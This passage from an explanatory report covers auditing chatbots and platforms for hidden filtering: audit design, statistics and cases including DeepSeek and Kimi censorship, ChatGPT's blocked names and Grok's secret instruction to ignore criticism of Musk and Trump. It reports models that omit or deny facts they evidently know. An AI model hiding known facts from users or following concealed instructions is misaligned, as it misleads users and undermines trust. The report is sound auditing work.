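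*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which compared the advertising TikTok showed to minors and adults, recommends using older accounts in future audits for a similar reason. Its simulated teenagers also had only one interest each, unlike most real teenagers.

Bot detection can end an audit early or distort its results. Ibrahim and colleagues paused each account for an hour after every ten videos to avoid detection, but TikTok still shut some accounts down. Because of shutdowns, internet failures and unusable pairs, only 323 of their 567 runs counted. They had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration, but had to stop after TikTok tightened its bot detection in November. If a platform removes more accounts from one group than the other, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable, so testers should report the losses for each group.

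A product may also treat a suspicious account differently without closing it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that new accounts and late-night use both make ChatGPT more likely to apply its teenage restrictions, so week-old accounts that a script runs overnight could easily get them. Twins wouldn't reveal this, because both would have the same restrictions. The comparison between conservative and liberal accounts would still be fair, but it would describe a version of ChatGPT that most adults never see.

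VPNs cause a similar problem when testing whether treatment depends on region. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared direct visits to 1,157 websites from a computer in each of five countries with visits through a VPN in the same country. Over the VPN, 713 of the sites behaved significantly differently in at least one country. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the choice of VPN company can also change the results. Both studies tested ordinary websites, but chatbot services can detect VPNs too, so it is safer to have someone in each country run the accounts there.

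The number of accounts is usually the tightest limit on an audit. Many services require a phone number or an identity check, and most forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. The *FORGETMENOT* researchers had to log in to each account by hand, completing CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) and two-factor checks, before their script could take over.

A small audit can still detect a consistent difference in treatment. Suppose a tester has three conservative and three liberal accounts, and every conservative account gets more refusals than every liberal one. There are 20 ways to label three of the six accounts conservative and the other three liberal, and two of them give a split this extreme, so p is 0.10. With four accounts on each side there are 70 ways, and p falls to 0.03. Eight accounts are enough to show that a chatbot consistently refuses one side more often, but far too few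 to confirm a 3-point excess in one side's refusal rate.

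## Crowdsourced audits and the analysis of many reports

Testers who create their own accounts soon run out of phone numbers, and their new accounts have little history. Crowdsourced audits avoid both problems by collecting evidence from a chatbot's real users, who volunteer complaints, run tasks that an auditor sets, or donate records of their past use. These three kinds of evidence support very different conclusions, even when the number of submissions is the same.

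### Why a pile of complaints proves little

If people send a chatbot ten million prompts a day on sensitive subjects and it refuses 0.1% of them by chance, it will produce 10,000 refusals a day even with no filter. If users post screenshots of one in 200 of those refusals on social media, that makes 50 new screenshots a day, which is more than enough for a viral thread.

Now suppose the company adds a filter that doubles the number of refusals. The screenshots rise to 100 a day. But they would also rise to 100 if twice as many people asked about the subject, or if the first thread made users twice as likely to post. The number of complaints depends on three things:

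complaints = prompts × refusal rate × share of refusals that users report

Only the refusal rate is evidence of a filter, and outsiders usually don't know the other two numbers.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, partly solved this problem when it investigated YouTube. In 2020 it released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed it, but only 1,662 (4.4%) sent a report. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who reported nothing, so Mozilla could calculate rates as well as totals.

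The totals alone would have been misleading. Of the 3,362 reports, 71% were about videos that YouTube had recommended, but a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove at least 70% of the time people spent watching. If recommended videos were no worse than any others, we would expect them to attract roughly that share of the reports. Report rates are more useful. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, though even that gap may be partly psychological, since people might be slower to complain about a video they chose themselves.

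A few enthusiasts can also distort a total. Mozilla excluded its two most active volunteers, who sent 231 and 109 reports, while the next most active sent 65. For complaints about a chatbot, counting each user once is simpler because no one has to decide how many reports are too many.

Research assistants then reviewed about a third of the reports. They estimated that, under its own rules, YouTube should not have hosted or recommended 12.2% of the reported videos. The other reports may still have been honest, because Mozilla had deliberately left "regret" undefined. Someone collecting complaints about filtering should define the event more narrowly, for example as a refusal or an error message, and ask for the whole conversation.

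Complaints are most useful for deciding what to test. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses chat logs from 19 people, many of whom had come forward because they felt a chatbot had harmed them. Logs like these can show, message by message, how a conversation went wrong, but not how often this happens, because people whose chats went well had no reason to come forward.

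### Giving everyone the same task

An auditor can fix the base-rate problem by recruiting people who haven't complained and asking all of them to send the same prompts. In the study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users did this kind of task, pasting 13 set prompts into their own accounts.

Suppose 1,000 recruits each send one suspect prompt and one control prompt. If the chatbot refuses 0.1% of prompts by chance, the auditor should see about one refusal of each. If a filter also blocks the suspect prompt on 2% of accounts, about 21 recruits will get a refusal for the suspect prompt and about one for the control. McNemar's test would easily distinguish that result from chance. Because every recruit sends both prompts and reports both outcomes, refused or not, the auditor doesn't have to guess how many people tried each prompt or what share of them reported the result.

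This works only if the recruits aren't selected for their suspicions. The invitation should ask for chatbot users, not for people who have experienced censorship, and the instructions shouldn't reveal which prompt is suspect. Some recruits may get an ordinary answer, lose interest and never submit it, so the auditor should publish how many people started the task and how many finished.

Mozilla's next YouTube study, *Does this button work?*, moved from collecting complaints to running a randomized experiment with 22,722 participants. Users had complained that YouTube kept recommending videos they had rejected. The study's extension added a "Stop Recommending" button and randomly assigned each participant to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", "Remove from watch history" or, for the control group, nothing.

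The control group was essential because YouTube might stop recommending a subject for reasons unrelated to user feedback. Mozilla explained to participants that the group showed what would have happened without feedback. Compared with that baseline, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, "Remove from watch history" 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

Many users had told Mozilla that the buttons changed nothing. Mozilla's figures suggest that they were only partly right, although Mozilla wrote in its summary that they were right. Two of the buttons did very little, but one prevented nearly half of the unwanted recommendations. An individual user could easily miss that effect without a comparison.

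### Letting volunteers choose their own tests

Auditors can have other people write some of the prompts. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an event at the hacking conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies. Events like this can uncover failures that experts would not think to test for, but because people choose their own prompts, the results don't give a failure rate.

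*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more structured approach, a website where ordinary users look for bias in Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, by entering two prompts and comparing the results side by side. In a trial, 45 university students submitted 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they compared them with the images for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

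About 74% of the reports compared different prompts, so the students ran simple differential tests after only a short introduction. A chatbot version could also show answers side by side, with several runs of each prompt.

The students could also read examples from experts and see what other students had reported. This helped them get started, and those who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt. But some of their reports were close variations on the examples, and about 69% of the tags they used for affected groups were for race or gender. In an audit of hidden filtering, a volunteer who reads that a chatbot protects Senator A will probably test Senator A. We could learn little from a hundred such reports about how the chatbot treats other senators, even if all were true. It is safer to hide other people's results until a volunteer has submitted their own.

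Deng and colleagues then asked 84 crowdworkers whether each report was clear and whether they understood why someone might find the images harmful. Those are reasonable questions about bias, which is partly a matter of judgement. People checking a report of hidden filtering should instead send the prompt again, along with a control, because it doesn't matter how many people find a refusal suspicious.

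Checkers shouldn't decide whether a report is true by majority vote, since most of them would get a normal answer during a staged rollout. Deng and colleagues saw a similar problem when most checkers didn't understand a few reports that the researchers did, possibly because the students who wrote those reports belonged to minorities with few members among the checkers.

### Donated chat histories

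ChatGPT users can download their entire history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Researchers can ask users to donate these files. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used files donated by 80 people.

The files record when each message was created, which model the company says it used, and the status of each response. An auditor checking a complaint about rerouting could therefore see which model is listed for thousands of ordinary messages. Donors wrote most of these before they had heard of the complaint, so a viral post can't have influenced those conversations.

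The files can also help explain why two people get different answers. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about users, 96% of them without the user explicitly asking. ChatGPT may therefore have saved quite different memories about two donors without either of them realising it.

Donated chat histories contain control prompts only by chance. If ChatGPT switched models more often when donors wrote about their health, the cause might be the subject, the length of the messages or the time of day. Auditors can best use these histories to find patterns, which they can then test by asking the same donors to run a set task.

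Some privacy measures can make follow-up tests with donors impossible. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, so it couldn't delete a history if its donor later asked and couldn't have gone back to a particular donor to repeat a prompt. An auditor who needs follow-up tests can instead give each donor a coded identifier and store it separately from any names.

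Removing personal details from donated chat histories can also remove evidence of filtering. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. To protect the donors, a program replaced details such as the names of people and places with generic labels. If users said that a politician's name triggered a filter, the same program might remove that name. The auditor should exempt a list of public figures before running the program.

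Donors are also not typical users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) required them to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. People also drop out at every stage. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants finished the first study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers invited those 767 back and received 425 histories, about 15% of the original group.

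Researchers can measure some of this selection. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared the 237 people who donated logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, with participants who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the service longer and confided in it more. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and uses that estimate to correct the main result. The correction depends on an accurate model of the decision to donate. If people donated because they suspected a filter and nobody asked them about it, the correction could easily leave that bias in place.

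### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

Crowdsourcing can produce a lot of data from few people. An analyst who treats every record as independent evidence can wrongly conclude that a filter exists. Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated this in their audit of TikTok, which used public view counts instead of volunteers.

Researchers wanted to know whether TikTok was hiding one side of political disputes. They chose 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Donald Trump, US immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. From 3 to 28 April 2026, three months after the dispute over TikTok's outage, a program recorded the views on these accounts' posts every hour. It collected 556,946 readings from 2,753 videos. The researchers measured reach as views per 1,000 followers.

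Tracking a fixed list of accounts was a sensible choice. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools for collecting TikTok data and found that they returned very different videos for the same hashtag or keyword. The tools gave complete and consistent results only when the researchers looked up particular accounts.

Ibrahim and Girmay had three AI models vote on which videos were about the chosen topics, and assigned each video the political side of the account that posted it. In their first analysis, they pooled all the hourly readings from each side, as many earlier studies had. Pro-Palestine videos seemed to have less reach than pro-Israel ones, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The p-value for the Trump comparison was too small for the software to represent.

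They then reduced each account to a single number, the median of the highest reach that its videos on the topic had achieved. Only 57 of the 67 accounts had posted enough to be included, and some of them counted towards more than one topic. The difference disappeared:

| Topic | Accounts on each side | Cliff's delta | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 17 and 14 | 0.08 | −0.34 to 0.49 | 0.71 |
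| Israel and Palestine | 13 and 12 | 0.06 | −0.41 to 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Immigration enforcement | 6 and 5 | 0.07 | −0.67 to 0.73 | 0.93 |

Cliff's delta compares every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first side has the higher value, minus the share in which the second side does. The 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump accounts make 238 pairs. The pro-Trump account had the greater reach in about 129 of them and the anti-Trump account in about 109, so delta is (129 − 109) / 238, or 0.08. If one side had the greater reach in every pair, delta would be 1 or −1.

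### Pseudoreplication and the design effect

Treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. A video with 10,000 views at noon will probably have about 10,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. In this audit, the correlation between readings of the same video was 0.98, where 1 would mean they were identical.

The design effect measures how much this repetition exaggerates the size of a sample. The 940 videos on the chosen topics had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, so:

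design effect = 1 + (184 − 1) × 0.98 ≈ 180

Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent readings, roughly one per video. Even that figure is too high, because the videos came from only a few dozen accounts and videos from the same account tend to have similar reach.

Inflating the sample size can make the p-value far too small. Many common tests divide the observed difference by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Counting each observation 180 times therefore multiplies the test result by √180, or about 13.4. A difference of one standard error, with an unremarkable p of 0.32, becomes a difference of 13.4 standard errors, with p below 10⁻⁴⁰.

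Ibrahim and Girmay confirmed the problem by randomly shuffling the accounts' political labels 3,000 times and repeating the analysis each time. Shuffling removed any real connection between politics and reach, so a sound test should find a "significant" difference in only about 5% of the shuffles. The account-level test found one in 4%, but the pooled test found one in 95%, which means it would almost always have indicated suppression, whatever TikTok was doing.

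Pseudoreplication exaggerates the certainty of a difference but not its size, so it can't explain why delta in the Trump comparison fell from 0.40 when the researchers compared videos to 0.08 when they compared accounts. The drop probably occurred because comparing videos gives the most weight to the accounts that posted most. Some accounts posted a single video on a topic and one posted 164, so a few prolific accounts with unusual reach could create a gap that most accounts on their side don't share.

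The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. The median pro-Palestine account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, but among accounts covering that conflict, having more followers barely increased a video's views. If two accounts got the same number of views, the one with 3.6 times as many followers would have only 28% as many views per follower (1 / 3.6) and would look suppressed even if TikTok treated both identically.

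The pro-Israel videos had also been gathering views for longer, with a median age of 128 hours when tracking began, compared with less than an hour for the pro-Palestine videos. Finally, the pro-Palestine accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did, so their audiences differed. When the researchers compared only English videos, the account-level difference was still not significant.

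### What the TikTok result rules out

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected an effect of a stated size. Here the confidence intervals rule out a delta above about 0.5 in favour of the pro-Trump or pro-Israel accounts, which would mean those accounts won at least 75% of the pairs. There was too little data on immigration enforcement to conclude anything.

Using the same accounts, the researchers also found that anti-Trump and pro-Palestine videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the other side, with deltas of 0.51 and 0.64. These differences remained statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple testing, though not after the strictest correction the researchers tried. The results suggest that the audit wasn't too small or noisy to detect large differences.

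But a delta of 0.5 is large by a common rule of thumb, which counts anything above about 0.47 as large and anything above 0.33 as medium. The paper says its intervals rule out "moderate-to-large" suppression, but they rule out only large suppression. TikTok could have favoured pro-Trump accounts enough for them to win 70% of the pairs, a delta of 0.4, and the result would still be within the interval.

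The account-level test could also miss a filter that acts on individual posts, so the researchers compared videos while adjusting for followers and age and allowing for similarities between videos from the same account. Pro-Trump videos got an estimated 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6 times. A test better suited to so few accounts gave p = 0.22, so there is no good evidence of a difference, but the confidence interval is too wide for the result to be strong evidence of equal treatment.

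The audit is therefore convincing evidence that the pooled analysis was wrong, but much weaker evidence that TikTok was fair. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge that smaller effects remain possible and that view counts can't separate TikTok's decisions from its users' tastes.

### Shadowbans on Twitter

Shadowbans are easier to test for when testers can check something more definite than reach. On Twitter (now X), a tester could search for an account by its exact name and see whether it appeared. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, ran checks like this on more than 2.5 million profiles. They looked for accounts missing from search suggestions or search results, and for tweets that other users couldn't see.

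Each sample started with one of four kinds of account and expanded to the people those accounts had interacted with. Restricted accounts made up 2.34% of the samples that started with random users, 1.97% of those that started with bots, 0.74% of those that started with celebrities and 0.50% of those that started with members of the French parliament.

Twitter denied shadowbanning and blamed bugs for some of the restrictions. But the restricted accounts were clustered, whereas a bug that struck at random would have spread them fairly evenly. In one group of 703 connected accounts, roughly 319 (45%) were restricted, compared with the 16 or so expected from a random bug. The probability of a random bug restricting that many was about 10⁻³¹⁵.

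Like the one from TikTok, this p-value depends on treating each account as independent, but that is no reason for suspicion here because independence was the claim under test. The tiny p-value shows that restrictions did not strike connected accounts independently.

This study concludes that random bugs are very unlikely to explain the restrictions. Ibrahim and Girmay cite it for nearly the opposite claim, that much of the public evidence for shadowbans fails under closer examination. The study's conclusion doesn't show that the restrictions were deliberate, however, because bugs don't have to be random. A faulty spam filter might restrict a whole group of friends who retweet one another.

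In *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2021) checked 41,092 accounts in six rounds over about a year and found that 6.2% had at least one restriction at some point. This is consistent with the lower figures from the French team, who checked each account in a single month. Jaidka and colleagues had more chances to catch a temporary restriction, and they also counted a milder one, in which Twitter moved an account's replies behind a "show more replies" button.

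*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) analysed about 25,000 accounts. Twitter was more likely to restrict accounts that behaved like bots and less likely to restrict verified and older accounts. It also pushed down replies more often from accounts that discussed politics, including topics associated with both the left and the right. A conservative user could therefore have correctly noticed the effect but wrongly concluded that Twitter was targeting conservatives.

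A later poster by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, reports that hashtags such as #BLM and #Pride were linked to restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021.

Surveys of users can't replace these checks, even when the rates look similar. Inforrm (2022), a media law blog, cites a survey of 1,006 social media users in which 4.1% said Twitter had shadowbanned them. That is between the two measured rates, but nobody checked whether those were the users Twitter had restricted.

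### Five steps for a chatbot audit

Ibrahim and Girmay end with five recommendations for visibility audits, and these recommendations need only small changes to work for chatbots. Suppose an auditor recruits 200 volunteers to investigate a complaint that a chatbot refuses questions about Senator A. Each volunteer sends 20 questions about Senator A and the same 20 about Senator B, for a total of 8,000 messages.

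1. Analyse the results by independent unit. For each volunteer, the auditor subtracts the refusal rate for Senator B from the rate for Senator A, which gives 200 numbers to analyse instead of 8,000. The auditor should also report the design effect. If answers to the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for each senator's questions is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 4,000 messages about Senator A are worth only about 380 independent ones.

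2. State what the independent unit is, and why. If the complaint is that the chatbot filters certain accounts, the unit is the account. If it is that the chatbot filters a whole subject, the questions matter too, and there are only 20 of them no matter how many volunteers take part. A mixed-effects model can allow for both.

3. Remove other explanations. Sending both sets of questions from the same account already controls for the volunteer's plan, region and app version. The auditor still needs to randomise the order, and to check that the two senators' scandals are equally sensitive.

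4. Write the plan in advance and publish every reasonable version of the analysis. Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 versions of theirs, of which 19 gave a significant result, so anyone free to pick a favourite could have found one. The auditor can also repeat the shuffled-label check by tossing a coin for each volunteer to decide whether to swap the two senators' labels. If the analysis finds a significant difference in far more than 5% of the shuffles, something is wrong with it.

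5. Report how large an effect the audit could have missed. If the filter always fires on the accounts it affects and none of the 200 volunteers encounters it, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it reaches no more than about 1.5% of accounts like theirs.

Ibrahim and Girmay would make causal claims only from randomised experiments on the platform itself, because an outsider can't assign political views to TikTok's creators. A chatbot auditor, however, can choose which name goes into each question and the order in which volunteers send the questions. If refusals then differ consistently between names, that is good evidence that the name caused the difference, though it doesn't show why the chatbot reacts to the name.

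## Finding the cause: policy, training, software fault or outage

Suppose an audit has confirmed that a chatbot refuses questions about Senator A and answers the same questions about Senator B. The company may have written a rule about Senator A or trained the model in a way that discourages the subject, or a faulty update may have caused the refusals. Each cause tends to produce a different pattern of refusals, so the tester can rule some of them out by repeating the test through other access routes, on other subjects and on other dates.

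| Cause | Other routes to the same model | Unrelated subjects | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter or instruction around the model | The effect disappears on a route that bypasses it | Usually normal | Can start or stop on any day |
| Training | The effect persists in downloaded weights | Neighbouring subjects may suffer too | Starts with a new model version |
| A software fault | Often only one product or app version has it | Often affected | Starts with an update and ends with a fix |
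| An outage | Everything on the failed servers has trouble | Affected | Starts suddenly and usually ends within hours or days |

An outage is the easiest cause to recognise because it also affects harmless subjects, as one did with recipe videos on TikTok. The other causes can overlap, as when a company deliberately builds a filter but puts the wrong name in it.

### Comparing the app, the API and the downloaded model

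The quickest way to locate a filter is to send the same request to the same model by two routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about companies' annual reports, with extracts attached. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions as "high risk" when the requests went through Moonshot's own API. It answered all 20 when the researchers sent identical requests through a third-party service that forwarded them to Moonshot's servers.

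Training can't easily explain that difference, because the same model was able to answer, but a filter on Moonshot's direct route can. Alternating between the two routes is safest, as with matched prompts.

The filter's trigger is harder to identify. Eight of the 20 refusals concerned Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions the Hong Kong protests. But six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The study reasonably calls these apparent false positives, but they also show how easily someone could guess the wrong trigger from a list of refusals. Deleting the sentence about Xi and resending the question would directly test whether that sentence triggered the filter.

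Testers can run a stronger test if they can download a model's weights and use it without the company's servers. If the model refuses a question on the tester's own computer, with no added instructions or filters, the refusal comes from its training. If the downloaded copy answers but the hosted version of the same model refuses, the company has probably added instructions or a filter. Outsiders can't download closed models such as GPT and Claude, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls the boundary between training and filtering in such models "empirically opaque".

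### DeepSeek filters in more than one place

Outsiders have been able to examine DeepSeek's chatbot, API and downloadable weights. Reporters Without Borders saw answers vanish in the chatbot, which suggests an output filter.

The API has a filter too. In the finance study, three DeepSeek models (R1, V3.1 and V3.2) refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, and the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Because the error was the same for all three models, the cause is much more likely to be a shared filter than training.

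A third layer of filtering is in the model's weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1's political censorship persisted when people ran the model privately. The researchers first had to separate this censorship from the effects of ordinary safety training. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, often because the prompts asked for something harmful. The researchers therefore built their own set, dropping any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe.

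The researchers kept only the prompts that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all. That set can't show how often R1 censors, so they also wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories. It refused outright on only 2.7% of the original set. For the rest, it gave a stock answer praising or defending China, which a tester who searched only for refusals would have missed.

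A test of downloaded weights can still mislead if the tester downloads the wrong model. DeepSeek also published six smaller models distilled from R1, which it made by training existing models on R1's answers. Many people call these "R1" too. They censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts, so someone who tried one and got a full answer about Tiananmen Square could wrongly conclude that only DeepSeek's servers filter the subject. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, similarly reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that there was.

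The language of the test affects the results for downloaded models too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so testers can also compare its reasoning with its answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic.

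Twelve topics (1.9%) produced no reasoning and no answer. Four of them returned the "Content Exists Risk" error and eight returned an empty reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning was about the topic, but the answer contained none of the keywords from the prompt. None of the 20 harmless control topics showed either pattern.

Twenty controls are too few to make that contrast convincing by itself. If 11.1% of harmless topics also lost all their keywords, there would be about a 9% chance (0.889²⁰) of finding no such case among 20. The researchers' better test measured how many of the keywords in the reasoning also appeared in the answer. Fewer did for sensitive topics than for harmless ones, with p = 0.001 for specific events and p = 0.029 for general issues.

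They also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as what R1 should have written. Words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's. But V3 is an imperfect reference because it has its own style and it censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it.

The audit and *R1dacted* seem to disagree about how heavily R1 censors, perhaps because they define censorship differently. *R1dacted* counted stock pro-government answers as censorship, while the audit counted only blocks and answers that had lost every keyword. The audit suggests that *R1dacted* found more censorship because it tested distilled models, but this is less likely because those models censored almost nothing.

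If a fact appears in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, the model wasn't ignorant of it. The omission alone doesn't show whether the model learned to leave the fact out or a filter removed it before the answer reached the user. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike distinguished between these causes for one kind of refusal by running the full R1 weights without DeepSeek's servers. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. Since no outside filter was present, the refusals must have come from the weights.

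The reasoning isn't always so useful. In the cases that Naseh and colleagues collected, R1 left its reasoning empty and gave only a stock answer or refusal. This is suspicious because R1 normally writes several paragraphs of reasoning, but it leaves no facts to compare with the answer.

### Does the model know what it denies?

Censored models might give false answers because they never learned the truth. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues tested this on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). They wrote 90 questions about 12 censored topics and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

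Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen3 model stated 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it further on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored topics, it stated 73%. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must have known them already. When the researchers showed the models their own answers as another model's work, they also picked out the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

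The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 tended to answer badly but not always refuse, so the 26% doesn't describe its answers about China in general. Simpler techniques also made a newer version of R1 and two other large Chinese models much more truthful, which suggests the result isn't limited to small models.

These experiments rule out missing knowledge as the main explanation, but they don't prove that a developer decided to suppress the facts. A model could learn both the facts and the official denials from the same collection of web pages. However, further training on even ordinary chat examples made Qwen3 more truthful. This result fits better with behavior added late in training, which later examples can partly undo, than with a habit absorbed from the training data as a whole.

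Testers can also check whether a refusal comes from general caution by varying how provocative the question is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) did this and found that Chinese models refused even the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording grew more extreme. A general safety rule should produce Phi-4's pattern. Refusing regardless of wording suggests that the subject itself is restricted.

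### The name ChatGPT couldn't say

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, delete what it had written and display an error. Many suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had used his influence to have his name removed.

Outsiders located the filter within days. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the name stopped ChatGPT in any context but worked normally in OpenAI's API and its developer testing site. The model could evidently write the name, so the block was in the ChatGPT product.

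The next step was to find out whether the filter reacted to a person or to a sequence of letters. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) reported that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. A user who posted *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* on OpenAI's forum found that ChatGPT could also interpret the name when it was encoded. These results fit a simple list of forbidden names, which would miss both forms, better than a filter that identified the person, which should have caught at least one.

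404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error in ChatGPT, and other users added Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely accused Turley of sexual harassment and Hood of bribery. Hood had threatened to sue, and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 to filter out the false statements about him. OpenAI therefore appeared to be blocking the names of people who had complained.

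Ars Technica tested that theory with control names. The name of Mark Walters, a radio host who was suing OpenAI for defamation, caused no error. Zittrain and Turley were cited in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times had brought against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited in it caused no error. A lawsuit alone didn't put someone on the list, though past complaints remain the most plausible explanation for several of the names.

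Only OpenAI could explain how the name "David Mayer" came to be blocked. It first made a general statement about protecting people's privacy, then said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. It had removed the block by 3 December. The other names stayed blocked, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI wouldn't explain why.

The users were right that ChatGPT had a hidden filter for the name, but probably wrong that Rothschild had requested it, since he said he had never asked to be removed. OpenAI's explanation is believable because many people share the name and the block disappeared quickly, but outsiders can't check it, and it covers only one of the names.

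### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

Three months later, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found much more direct evidence. They asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and read the reasoning it displayed before its answer. The reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

A chatbot can invent instructions that don't exist, so a single screenshot of Grok describing its instructions would have been weak evidence. If new chats on unconnected accounts produce the same wording, invention is much less likely, because made-up text usually varies. The best control is to ask the same question about a similar pair of public figures. If Grok mentioned an instruction only for Musk and Trump, the question probably wasn't prompting it to make one up.

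In this case, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line had been in Grok's system prompt. He said an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without approval, and that xAI had removed it once users pointed it out.

The users' theory was therefore largely correct. Someone at the company had deliberately told Grok to disregard criticism of its owner and of the president. No test of Grok could have shown whether the employee acted alone. Reading the instruction was also not enough to tell how much it had changed Grok's answers. A tester would have needed to ask the same questions before and after xAI removed it.

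### Anthropic's faults of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening its models when demand was high. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a September incident report, attributed the problem to two unrelated bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew after 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3.

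If Anthropic had weakened Claude to cope with demand, as suspected, answers should have got worse in busy hours and recovered at night. A bug, which was the company's explanation, should instead have made answers worse from a particular date until someone fixed it. A user who had run the same tasks around the clock since July could have checked which pattern the results fit, but would have needed a great many tasks, because the first bug did not affect most requests.

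Comparing the app with the API would have helped little, since the incident report lists the website, the API and Claude Code among the affected services. Users established that something was wrong, and Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. Anthropic is the only source for the causes and dates, and for the statement that it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand.

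The three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would have been easier to locate because they did not affect the API. Someone who ran the same programming tasks with the same model through both Claude Code and the API could have traced the problem to Claude Code without knowing what had changed.

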